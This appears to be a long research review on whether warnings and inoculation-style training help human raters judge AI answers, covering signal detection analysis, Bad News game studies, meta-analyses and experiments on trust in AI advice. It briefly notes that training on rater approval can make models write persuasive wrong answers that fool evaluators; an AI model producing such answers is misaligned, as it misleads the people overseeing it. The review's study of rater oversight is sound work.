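> Some wrong answers are hard to spot because they sound just like correct ones. Suppose a driver travels 60 km at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h, and a model gives this answer for the whole trip: "The average speed is exactly 45 km/h. This follows directly from the standard formula, (30 + 60) ÷ 2." This is wrong because the driver spends two hours going out and only one hour coming back, so the slower speed counts for more. Dividing the total distance by the total time, 120 km by 3 hours, gives 40 km/h. A correct answer can sound just as sure: "The average speed is exactly 40 km/h. This follows directly from the standard formula, 120 ÷ 3." So it's better to ignore the tone and check for yourself the step that the conclusion depends on.

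The bare notice is quick to read, but it mentions confidence only in connection with wrong answers. Raters could easily conclude that confident answers are suspect, and the notice gives them nothing else to act on. The second version prevents that conclusion and is also short enough to show often, but it doesn't explain how to find an error.

The full version has all the parts of an inoculation. Many readers will find 45 km/h plausible at first, which creates some threat, and anyone can confirm the correct answer with simple arithmetic. The matching correct answer, which is not part of McGuire's method, is meant to keep raters from learning to treat words like "exactly" as signs of an error.

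The full version takes about a minute to read, but it could fail in two ways. Raters who see the mistake at once may feel safer than before, so the project should pilot the example and replace it if nearly everyone spots the error. Others may learn only to watch for mistakes in average speeds, as McGuire's students learned to resist only the arguments they had seen refuted. A second example could cover a different kind of error, such as a real citation that doesn't support the claim attached to it.

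A trial comparing the second and third versions should end both with the instruction to find the key step and check it. Otherwise the full version might do better only because it tells raters to check.

### Where the theory fits raters badly

Classic inoculation protects an existing belief, but a rater starting a new question often has no belief about the answer. McGuire doubted that all his findings would extend beyond truisms. He reasoned that people who know a belief is controversial are already motivated to look for support, and might even avoid a refutation that reminds them of strong opposing arguments. According to 1619 Education, the psychologist Sander van der Linden thought McGuire was wrong to limit inoculation to unchallenged beliefs, and argued that it can also help people who have already absorbed some misinformation. If he is right, experienced raters who have approved many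 persuasive wrong answers could still benefit. But this broader use of inoculation still concerns beliefs about a particular subject, such as climate change.

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, faces the same difficulty in applying the theory to AI users. He writes that there is no existing attitude to protect, so the aim is to develop a new skill, deciding how far to trust each output. He also points out that the system's persuasive style comes from training on user approval, not from any intent to manipulate. He says the idea is untested for AI and offers only informal observations from his own courses, where students became more selective after AI errors caught them out.

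The theory could still apply to a belief that raters do hold. Many may assume they would notice a wrong answer if they read it carefully. This assumption resembles a truism because people hold it confidently and rarely test it, and the average-speed example could threaten it. The aim would then be the reverse of McGuire's, since the warning should weaken the belief so that raters start checking.

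The measure of success is a more serious problem. McGuire's students did well if an attack failed to change their minds, and every attack was propaganda written for the experiment. A student could have scored perfectly by dismissing every opposing argument unread, but a rater who did the same would reject every correct answer along with the wrong ones. Experiments of this kind therefore show that inoculation makes people harder to persuade, which could mean that raters would become either better at telling correct answers from wrong ones or less willing to accept any answer.

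Inoculation can also protect beliefs that don't deserve protection. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year. When Fransen and colleagues tested McGuire's original truisms on Dutch students, average agreement ranged from 6.25 to 11.73 out of 15, well below the level needed for a statement to count as a truism.

### Does confident wording indicate error?

Whether raters should distrust confident wording depends on how often it accompanies wrong answers compared with correct ones. Bayes' rule gives the adjustment:

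odds that a confident answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers that are confident ÷ share of correct answers that are confident)

If 80% of wrong answers and 80% of correct answers are confident, the last term is 1 and raters should ignore the wording. Suppose instead that a fifth of all answers are wrong, and that 90% of wrong answers but only 60% of correct ones are confident. A confident answer then has a 27% chance of being wrong. A little extra caution makes sense, but rejecting every confident answer would be a mistake. If 60% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones are confident, a confident answer has only a 14% chance of being wrong, and distrusting confident answers would penalise the more reliable ones.

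Ignoring an uninformative cue helps raters who have been relying on it. In an invented example, half the answers are correct, half of each group use confident wording, and the content alone gives raters a d′ of 1. Some raters find confident answers more convincing by one standard deviation, some ignore the wording, and some find confident answers less convincing by the same amount. Each group uses the single cut-off that gives it the highest accuracy:

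| How raters treat confident wording | Approve confident, correct | Approve confident, wrong | Approve hedged, correct | Approve hedged, wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a sign of correctness | 84% | 50% | 50% | 16% | 67% |
| They ignore it | 69% | 31% | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| As a sign of error | 50% | 16% | 84% | 50% | 67% |

A warning that moves raters from the first row to the second improves their judgement. If it moves them to the third, the improvement disappears, because they now favour less confident wrong answers as often as they used to favour confident ones. If they mark confident answers down by two standard deviations, accuracy falls to 62%, which is worse than before the warning.

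Ignoring the wording improves accuracy by only about two percentage points here, and the gain could be smaller in practice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation raised agreement by about 0.33 standard deviations for correct answers and 0.17 for wrong ones. If a cue moved raters that little, ignoring it would improve accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Several cues together may influence raters more, but checking can improve accuracy much more than ignoring the wording does. If raters ignored the wording and checking raised their d′ from 1 to 2, accuracy would reach 84%. This is the main reason to prefer a warning that gives raters a check to carry out.

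Misinformation researchers have a similar dispute about whether reliable surface signs exist. The philosopher Daniel Williams and others argue that they do not. Emotional language, for example, appears in accurate reports of disasters as well as in false ones, so people who learn to distrust it will also distrust some accurate news. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* notes the disagreement and cites Williams's essay *Misinformation is not a virus, and you cannot be vaccinated against it* as a critique.

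Inoculation researchers reply that outright falsehoods are less common than misleading content. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* argues that the bigger problem is content that combines a grain of truth with a known manipulation technique. On this view, people benefit from recognising the technique even when some of the facts are right. Inoculation researchers also cite their own analysis of 33 experiments, which reports that inoculation helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news. Stafford finds that result fairly persuasive but worries that the experiments may share a flaw because they came from one research group. If the false items they used carried clear but unrealistic signs of being false, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news.

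The reply works best for techniques that are faults in themselves. A false dichotomy is always bad reasoning, so a reader who spots one has found a real weakness, even if the conclusion is true. Confident wording is not a fault, because it is appropriate in a correct answer. For raters, the closest equivalents to manipulation techniques are contradictions, citations that don't support the claim and conclusions that don't follow from the previous steps. A warning can reasonably tell raters to look for these and ignore tone and length.

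Before telling raters that a cue doesn't predict whether an answer is correct, a developer should test the claim on a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong. The sample should come from the current model, because training can change how wrong answers are written. If the cue does predict errors, the developer can adjust the ratings for it afterwards and let raters concentrate on the content.

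### Whether to state how many answers are wrong

A warning could also tell raters what share of the answers is likely to be wrong. An accurate figure would help them decide how readily to accept an answer, but it would not help them tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

The formula for the best criterion in the previous section shows what a wrong figure could cost. The table assumes that raters have a d′ of 1, treat both kinds of error as equally costly and adjust perfectly to the share they are told:

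| Share of wrong answers in the notice | Actual share | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 97% | 81% | 81% |
| 50% | 20% | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 20% | 50% | 97% | 81% | 58% |

Overstating the share makes raters reject too many correct answers, and understating it makes them approve too many wrong ones. Either mistake lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points here. Real raters would probably adjust less, since people in the touch-detection experiments described earlier moved their criterion only slightly. And when errors are rare, even an accurate figure can lead raters to approve most wrong answers, as the first row shows.

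Developers rarely know the true share of wrong answers in ordinary work, since they pay raters partly to find it out. The share also varies by subject and changes when the model does. Some raters may treat a stated figure as a quota and start looking for answers to reject once they have approved several in a row. The figure is of little use to raters choosing the better of two answers, because they have to prefer one of them.

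For these reasons, a warning should normally leave the figure out. The word "some" in the three sample warnings may still lead raters to expect many errors, so a developer could add: "The number of wrong answers varies, and a batch may contain very few. Judge each answer separately." If wrong approvals are especially harmful, the developer should say so in the instructions and tell raters how sure they must be before approving an answer. Overstating the error rate might make raters just as strict, but it would also mislead them about the answers they are judging.

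## Whether inoculation helps people tell true news from false

Most inoculation experiments on misinformation have asked people to judge news, often headlines. Inoculated people usually believe fewer false headlines, but researchers disagree about why. Some find that people become better at telling true news from false, while others find that they only become more likely to call any headline false, which would make inoculation far less useful for raters.

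### The Bad News game

Much of the argument concerns Bad News, a free browser game that uses technique-based inoculation. The player plays someone who spreads misinformation to gain followers and credibility. The game shows posts that look like tweets, offers a choice of actions and rewards the misleading ones. Players earn a badge for each of the six techniques it introduces: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories, and provoking outrage by trolling. More than a million people have played the game, according to Seabrooke and colleagues, and it is available in over 20 languages.

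In a typical experiment, people rate how reliable tweet-like headlines are, play the game, and then rate headlines again. Roozenbeek and van der Linden ran the first evaluation in 2019 and found that players gave fake headlines lower ratings afterwards. Several later experiments had the same result. These studies compared average ratings, which mix people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones (discrimination) with their general tendency to rate headlines as reliable or unreliable (response bias).

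Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game called Go Viral!, using ROC curves to separate discrimination from response bias. Most of these studies had a control group that played Tetris or did nothing. When the true and fake items were comparable, neither game improved discrimination. Players gave more "false" responses to all items, including the true ones.

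Seabrooke and colleagues have since tabulated the effect sizes for Bad News. The table below covers Roozenbeek and van der Linden's evaluation and experiments by Basol and colleagues (2020), Maertens and colleagues (2021), Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021 and 2022) and Iyengar and colleagues (2023). Each figure is Cohen's d, the change from before the game to after it in standard deviations, which is not the same as d′. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Positive figures for response bias mean that people became more inclined to call headlines false, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

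| Experiment | People | Change in discrimination | Change in response bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019 | over 14,000 | 0.17* | 0.40* |
| Basol, 2020 | 198 | 0.09 (controls 0.05) | 0.47* (controls 0.12) |
| Maertens, 2021, experiment 1 | 118 | 0.12 (controls −0.20) | 1.40* (controls 0.55*) |
| Maertens, 2021, experiment 2 | 110 | 0.20 (controls 0.08) | 0.87* (controls 0.20) |
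| Roozenbeek, 2021, headline set A | 480 for both sets | 0.16 | 0.39* |
| Roozenbeek, 2021, headline set B | | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Roozenbeek, 2022, experiment 1 | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37* |
| Roozenbeek, 2022, experiment 2, set A | 968 for both sets | 0.13* | 0.19* |
| Roozenbeek, 2022, experiment 2, set B | | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Iyengar, 2023 | 1,002 | 0.45* | 0.15* |

In Basol's experiment, the players' discrimination improved by 0.09 and the control group's by 0.05, so the game added almost nothing. The players' response bias shifted towards distrust by 0.47, against 0.12 for the controls. Maertens's experiments show even larger shifts, although in the first one the controls also became much more suspicious.

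The critics do not count the improvement in the 2019 evaluation as good evidence, because of the ceiling effect described earlier. The other clear improvement came from Iyengar's study of Indian adults, which did not rotate its headline sets.

The table also contains some evidence that inoculation helps, because every change in the players' discrimination is positive, though most are too small to be significant on their own. An experiment comparing two groups needs about 1,570 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, and Basol had 198 people in total. A small improvement could therefore have gone unnoticed in most of these experiments, though it would still be much smaller than the usual shift in response bias.

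The choice of headlines also affected the results. In the 2021 experiment, the game made people clearly more suspicious of headlines in set A but hardly changed their response bias for set B. The game's developers have also questioned whether their real headlines were good enough to measure distrust. In supplementary data from Maertens (2020), 58 players' average rating of real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 after the game. According to a note to those data, the measure is unreliable because it used so few real headlines, and ratings of real news rose after the game in a related study. The shortage of real headlines is a fair objection to the claim that the game causes distrust, but it also makes it hard to establish that the game improves discrimination.

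### Tests by other researchers

Four teams of undergraduate psychology students in Canada repeated Basol's experiment with more true tweets. As in the original, players believed false tweets less after the game, but they also believed true tweets less, by the same or nearly the same amount. Seabrooke and colleagues report 353 participants for this work, no significant change in discrimination (p = 0.70), and a clear change in response bias (p < 0.001). The teams had not planned the signal detection analysis as their main test, but it used new data and a better set of true items, and its result agrees with the 2023 reanalysis.

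Seabrooke and colleagues ran the experiment described earlier to test whether the lack of rotation explained Iyengar's result. Across all 150 participants, neither discrimination nor response bias changed significantly. Among those who saw the headlines in Iyengar's original order, discrimination again did not change significantly, but response bias moved towards distrust.

This result leaves Iyengar's finding unexplained. If the second set of headlines had just been easier, people who saw the sets in the original order should have improved too. About 75 people saw them in that order, enough that an effect of 0.45 would very likely have shown up. The two samples may have differed in some relevant way, since Iyengar recruited through Indian colleges and Seabrooke through Prolific, an online research platform, where over half of the participants had a postgraduate education. The game may also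 have differed, since its developers update it from time to time.

The experiment is weaker evidence against a small benefit, because Seabrooke and colleagues were looking for an effect of at least 0.30, larger than all but one of the improvements in the table. Each test also had six fake headlines and only two true ones. A person's hit rate on the true headlines can therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%, whatever rating counts as approval, which makes it a very rough measure of trust in true news.

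Simpler measures than inoculation can also create distrust. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020) in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced people's belief in both true and false headlines. Clayton's team concluded that such warnings "pose a potential hazard" to trust in legitimate information. Of the treatments in this literature, this warning is the most similar to telling raters only that some of the answers they will see are confident but wrong.

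Stafford cites *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes and colleagues, 2024) as independent evidence that inoculation makes people more sceptical without making them better at telling true news from false. The finding in the paper's title is broader, and the interventions it tested included media literacy tips for spotting false news. Such tips resemble technique-based inoculation, but they need not include a threat or a weakened example. The study is therefore better evidence about giving people lists of warning signs than about inoculation in McGuire's sense.

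Inoculation on a single subject may have more specific effects. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* compared how people judged four kinds of statement after an inoculation that focused on accuracy. Participants became slightly better at recognising false statements that favoured delaying climate action (0.11 standard deviations). Their judgements of the other three kinds, which were true statements favouring delay and true and false statements favouring action, showed no meaningful change. General distrust would have lowered belief in all four kinds. The analysis was exploratory and the effect small, but it suggests that an inoculation can affect mainly the falsehoods it targets. This would matter most to rating projects limited to one field, where a warning can describe the errors that raters are likely to meet.

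### Two syntheses with different conclusions

Inoculation researchers answered their critics with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Its hierarchical Bayesian model estimates an overall effect while allowing the effect to differ between experiments. The researchers report that both games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall.

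Stafford describes the main graph, in which the ROC curve for inoculated people lies closer to perfect performance along its whole length than the curve for the control groups. Greater strictness alone would not produce this difference. Stafford also notes that the team preregistered its analysis and published its data and code, which makes it less likely that the result depends on a convenient choice of method.

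*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, comes to the opposite conclusion about inoculation. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once by using control groups as a common reference. Its authors searched four databases and obtained the individual responses of 30,530 people in 30 experiments. These are some of the main results, with 95% credible intervals in brackets:

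| Treatment | People treated | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.002 (−0.127 to 0.144) | 0.104 (0.008 to 0.212) |
| Media literacy | 5,015 | 0.078 (−0.002 to 0.161) | 0.106 (0.049 to 0.157) |
| Accuracy prompts | 1,150 | 0.044 (−0.101 to 0.203) | 0.002 (−0.091 to 0.086) |
| Financial incentives | 1,246 | 0.199 (0.089 to 0.314) | −0.017 (−0.091 to 0.053) |

Inoculation made people more distrustful of news overall but had no detectable effect on how well they told true news from false. Media literacy training made them more distrustful by about the same amount and may have slightly improved their ability to tell true news from false. Only financial incentives clearly improved that ability, and they did so without making people more distrustful.

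The estimate for inoculation is less certain than one would expect from a total of 30,530 participants. Only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main comparison had received inoculation, so its interval for d′ excludes a large benefit but not an improvement of 0.1. A larger version of the analysis included 2,711 people who had received inoculation and another 1,466 who had received inoculation and feedback together.

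Converting ratings into verdicts may also have affected the result. On a scale with an odd number of points, the middle rating means neither true nor false, so the analysts treated it as missing and excluded the people who gave it. Overall, they lost 27.68% of the sample. People who choose the middle rating are probably less sure than others, and inoculation may change how many people choose it. If it does, the remaining inoculated and control participants are no longer fully comparable, even though the experiments assigned them at random. A sensitivity analysis avoided this problem by using only experiments whose scales had an even number of points, but it included no inoculated participants.

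### Why the syntheses disagree

The two large analyses drew on different sets of experiments. Simchon and colleagues studied only inoculation, including videos as well as games. The network meta-analysis covered many kinds of prebunking, and most of its data came from people who had received other treatments or none. Simchon's team had many more inoculation experiments, so they could detect a much smaller improvement. If the real effect on discrimination is around 0.1, both analyses could be right about their own data, because only Simchon's team had enough data to detect an effect that small.

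Their findings on response bias are harder to reconcile. Most of the older Bad News experiments in the table show a clear shift towards distrust, whereas Simchon and colleagues found none overall. The mix of treatments may explain part of the difference, because an average that includes improved games and videos could hide the distrust that the original game produced. Seabrooke and colleagues also list three experiments by Leder and colleagues (2024), who added feedback exercises to the game. In one, people became more distrustful, but by less with feedback (0.16) than after the game alone (0.35). Of the other two, one found no change in response bias (0.00) and the other found a slight shift towards trust (−0.10).

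The network meta-analysis groups treatments differently, separating inoculation alone from inoculation with feedback. This gives a clearer answer about inoculation alone but leaves fewer people in that group. The analysis also separates inoculation from media literacy, although both can consist of teaching people the signs of misleading content. Combining the two categories would provide more data but would no longer test inoculation specifically.

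All 33 of Simchon's experiments came from the same research group, and Stafford worried that they might share a flaw. More experiments make an estimate more precise but don't remove a shared flaw. The 2023 reanalysis used data that the proponents had collected, which largely rules out the objection that critics designed their experiments to fail. But any problem with the proponents' headlines would affect the reanalysis too. The student replications and the Indian experiment are more informative than their size suggests because other teams collected the data. Neither found better discrimination, although both tested Bad News and not the videos.

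The choice of items may matter even more, since players could learn to spot fake headlines written around the six techniques without judging real news any better. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave little weight to experiments whose true and fake items were not comparable. Weighting these experiments the same as others will tend to make the estimated benefit larger.

Simchon and colleagues also describe the task both as telling credible content from manipulative content and as telling reliable news from unreliable news. A rater's task is closer to telling true from false, which is not quite the same as either.

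The analyses also measured discrimination differently. The 2023 reanalysis used the whole rating scale to draw ROC curves, while the network meta-analysis reduced ratings to true or false and then calculated d′ and c. As explained earlier, greater strictness alone can sometimes change d′, so the second method could have made the estimate for inoculation too high or too low.

The effect of inoculation may also vary with age. In the network meta-analysis, its effect on d′ was about 0.22 lower for people aged 30 to 49, and 0.24 lower for people over 50, than for those aged 18 to 29. The analysts made many such comparisons, so a few could have looked convincing by chance. If young adults do benefit more, two syntheses could disagree partly because their participants differed in age.

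Other meta-analyses do little to answer this question, because many inoculation studies measured only belief in false content. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Of these studies, 31 reported how credible people found misinformation, but only 12 reported how well people told it from real information. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a preprint covering 40 studies and 85,373 participants, examined only how credible people found misleading content and how likely they were to share it. A drop in either could reflect better judgement or general distrust.

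Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, describe a preregistered project that may help answer this question. It collects raw data from experiments on many kinds of intervention and calculates changes in d′ and c for each experiment. By June 2025 they had processed 13 experiments, mostly on labels, warnings attached to posts and media literacy, and none on inoculation. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether such interventions help people tell true news from false or just make them more sceptical. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach to Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a later review, also describes the disagreement and cites work from both sides.

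On present evidence, the original Bad News game probably does more to make people distrustful than to improve their judgement. The case for videos and improved games is stronger, but it depends heavily on one group's experiments and needs confirmation from other teams that choose their own headlines. A small average benefit from inoculation is plausible, but a large one is implausible, at least for the game, because other teams' experiments would probably have found it.

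### From headlines to long answers

The next table shows what each side's findings would mean for the unwarned raters in the earlier worked example, who approved 85% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. The first two treatments use estimates from the network meta-analysis. The last row assumes that inoculation raises d′ by 0.1 and leaves c unchanged. This matches the direction of Simchon and colleagues' result, but the 0.1 is only an illustration.

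| Treatment | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 50% |
| Inoculation, as in the network meta-analysis | 82% | 46% |
| Financial incentives, as in the network meta-analysis | 88% | 47% |
| Inoculation, if it improves discrimination slightly | 86% | 48% |

All of these changes are small. The network estimate for inoculation gives the lowest false approval rate, with almost no improvement in judgement. A developer who looked only at wrong answers would choose inoculation over financial incentives, which in this example also lead raters to approve more of the correct answers.

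A trial would need many raters to distinguish between the two accounts of inoculation. With 20 correct and 20 wrong test items per rater, about 300 raters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.1 in d′. Differences in ability between raters would raise that number. A pilot with 50 raters per group could detect a large benefit but would probably miss one as small as those in the news experiments.

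Distrust could do more harm when answers are long. A headline usually makes one claim, but a model's answer may make ten, and doubt about one of them may lead a rater to reject the whole answer. Suppose unwarned raters approve 98% of correct claims and 70% of wrong ones, and a warning makes them stricter, lowering these figures to 96% and 60% with almost no change in d′. The following table assumes that raters judge each claim independently and reject an answer if they doubt any part of it. The wrong long answer contains one wrong claim and nine correct ones.

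| Raters | Correct headline approved | False headline approved | Correct ten-claim answer approved | Wrong ten-claim answer approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 98% | 70% | 82% | 58% |
| Warned, more distrustful | 96% | 60% | 66% | 42% |

The same change in strictness makes raters reject only two more of every hundred correct headlines, but 15 more of every hundred correct long answers. Real raters don't judge every claim separately, and many will forgive a doubtful detail, so the actual loss of correct answers could be much smaller. Even so, a warning that seems nearly harmless in a headline experiment needs testing on answers of normal length.

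Raters may also start from a different response bias than news readers. Pfänder and Altay report that in 203 of 303 comparisons, people made slightly more errors on true news than on false news, so they were already somewhat sceptical. In Wen's experiments, evaluators approved about two-thirds of the wrong QuALITY answers written after RLHF. Such lenient raters might make fewer errors if they became more cautious.

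Even if Simchon and colleagues are right, the benefit may not extend to raters judging AI answers. Bad News teaches people to recognise techniques that its developers consider typical of misinformation, and it can help them tell true from false only if those techniques appear more often in false items than in true ones. A persuasive wrong answer from a model may have the same calm tone, headings and citations as a correct answer, with the error in one step of a calculation. It may contain no conspiracy theory, emotional language or attack on an opponent.

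Long answers give raters more to check than headlines do. A rater can open a citation, repeat a calculation or compare two passages that ought to agree. Seabrooke's participants had unlimited time, but they only had to rate how reliable each headline seemed. If a warning led raters to check answers in these ways, it could improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by more than the headline experiments suggest, provided they had enough time.

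## What warnings did to people judging AI answers and confident witnesses

In some experiments, people had to decide whether to believe an AI system, which is closer to the rater's task than judging headlines. Others tested instructions to jurors about eyewitnesses, who can also be confident and wrong. Short general warnings have sometimes improved people's judgement of AI answers, but they have not worked reliably in either field.

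### A warning beside every answer

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 18 general-knowledge questions, with answers laid out like ChatGPT's, to 419 US adults. Six answers were genuine, six contained a minor fabrication and six contained a major one. About half the participants saw a tag with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

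The researchers had GPT-3.5 write a correct answer to each question and then two false versions, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major one. In one case, the minor version changed a colour from white to a pale violet hue, and the major version changed it to neon green and called it a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The researchers counted a rating of 1 or 2 for a fabricated answer as recognising the fabrication.

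| Type of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Recognised as inaccurate, no warning | Recognised as inaccurate, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The warning significantly lowered ratings of minor fabrications (p = 0.026) and major ones (p = 0.002), but not of genuine answers (p = 0.671). General distrust would have lowered all three. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to 0.12 points for the change in genuine answers. The warning may have lowered their ratings slightly, but probably by less than the 0.16 points that minor fabrications lost.

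This is encouraging evidence for a bare notice, but it rests on average ratings, which can change simply because people use the scale differently. Warned participants may have marked answers "somewhat inaccurate" where they would otherwise have chosen "unsure". That would affect fabricated answers most if they already attracted more "unsure" ratings. An ROC curve drawn from the same five-point ratings would show whether the warning made participants better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

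The benefit was also modest. Even with the warning, participants missed 68% of the minor fabrications. They spent about 13 minutes on the 18 answers, or about 43 seconds each, and were paid the same however well they judged.

Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer, using buttons modelled on those OpenAI uses to collect feedback. Warned participants disliked more of the fabricated answers, but the warning had no significant effect on likes. Across both groups, people liked 52% of the minor fabrications and 34% of the major ones. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people like answers for reasons other than accuracy, such as topic or tone. A warning can therefore make people doubt an answer without stopping them from endorsing it. This matters to developers who collect endorsements rather than accuracy ratings.

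### A disclaimer on harder problems

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 US adults to answer five-option logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. Participants answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers at both stages. The researchers controlled the quality of the advice, so half of the LSAT advice was wrong.

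One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. A second group saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and explained that the model might not know the full context. A third group saw coloured highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group received advice that only implied an answer, so they had to work it out themselves.

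Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. They counted how often people adopted advice that was better than their own answer and how often they adopted advice that was no better. These rates correspond to a rater's hit rate and false approval rate, so they can be converted into d′ (discrimination) and c (response bias). In the table's figures for the jars, people adopted the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

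| Task and form of advice | Followed better advice | Followed advice that was no better | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| LSAT, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| LSAT, highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| LSAT, implied answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Jars, plain advice | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |
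| Jars, highlighting | 80% | 58% | 0.64 | −0.52 |
| Jars, implied answer | 45% | 45% | 0.00 | 0.13 |

On the LSAT questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. The disclaimer seems to have improved their judgement, since caution alone could not have led them to follow more of the correct advice. On the jar task, they followed less of both, and their ability to tell correct advice from wrong (d′) hardly changed, so the disclaimer seems only to have made them more cautious.

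Bo and colleagues summarize their results with the appropriate reliance ratio, which divides the first rate by the second. The disclaimer raised it from 1.17 to 1.62 on the LSAT (p = 0.04), the only significant improvement in the ratio on either task. They therefore conclude that such interventions reduce over-reliance but generally fail to improve appropriate reliance. The ratio is an imperfect guide because distrust alone can raise it. In the earlier worked example, the distrustful raters would have raised it from 1.7 to 2.3.

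The LSAT result is promising but uncertain. Each participant answered only two LSAT questions, so the gain of 0.44 in d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.3. The p-values also appear to come from one-sided tests, since two identical rates have a p-value of 0.5. The full results contain 36 comparisons with the plain advice, so one or two could easily have reached significance by chance. Final accuracy on the LSAT did not differ significantly between the groups.

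Participants who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as those who did not, whereas the implied answers nearly doubled the relative time spent on the jars. The disclaimer did have a useful effect on confidence in the LSAT task. Among participants who saw it, those who adopted wrong advice gained less confidence than those who adopted correct advice. No other group showed this pattern.

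### Why the two results differ

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bo and colleagues summarised the results of three interventions on two tasks, LSAT questions and jars, and only the disclaimer resembled Nahar's warning. On the LSAT questions it had a similar effect, reducing trust in wrong answers but not in correct ones. The main difference in results is between the LSAT questions and the jars.

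The most likely explanation is that people could find the errors in the LSAT task but not in the jar task. An LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it, so a suspicious participant can reread the passage and test the argument. In the jars, many beans were hidden behind others, so a suspicious participant could check the model's arithmetic but could not count the beans. The easiest response was to discount the advice.

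Nahar's participants also had errors they could spot. Asked why they judged answers to be fabricated, 71% mentioned unverifiable claims, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. A neon green colour and a secret kept by space agencies would strike many readers as odd. Persuasive errors from a well-trained model may contain no such oddities, and the same warning could then help less.

Warnings probably help more when errors are easier to see, but Nahar's results support this only weakly. The warning raised recognition of major fabrications by 9.0 percentage points and of minor ones by 6.5. On the standard-deviation scale used for d′, those gains are about 0.23 and 0.19. The difference is small, and it should have been much larger if visibility were the whole explanation.

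The studies also differ in what they measured. Nahar's participants lost nothing by lowering a rating, whereas Bo's had to decide whether to give up their own answer with money at stake. Liking an answer was the closest thing to such a decision in Nahar's study, and the warning did not significantly change it. Nahar's study was also more sensitive to small effects, because each person rated 12 fabricated answers. Bo's participants worked on every problem before seeing any advice. Bo and colleagues note that this can encourage careful thought, so it may have left less for the disclaimer to improve.

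A trial with raters could test the visibility explanation. Half of the wrong answers could contain errors that raters can find within the time limit, such as a mistake in a calculation they can repeat, and the other half could contain errors that no rater could find in that time. If the explanation is right, a warning will reduce approvals of the first half more than the second, and approvals of correct answers will change little.

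### Other warnings about AI

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether lowering people's trust in AI protects them from a particular misleading text. Most of the 603 US adults in the first of two experiments read a one-sided article that the researchers had assembled from ChatGPT's output. The article supported trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. One group first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and cannot tell accurate information from inaccurate. Another group saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

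The passage lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their views. The disclaimer had no significant effect on either. Spearing and colleagues call the passage an inoculation, but it targeted the source, not the article's arguments. In the second experiment, correcting the misleading content reduced the article's influence, but only the passage and correction together eliminated it.

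A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor way to evaluate a warning to raters, who could report trusting AI less and still approve the same wrong answers. The experiment provides less evidence about whether warnings help people tell accurate content from misleading content, because nobody had to compare the misleading article with an accurate one on the same subject. It also measured agreement with statements about economic policy, which depends partly on people's politics.

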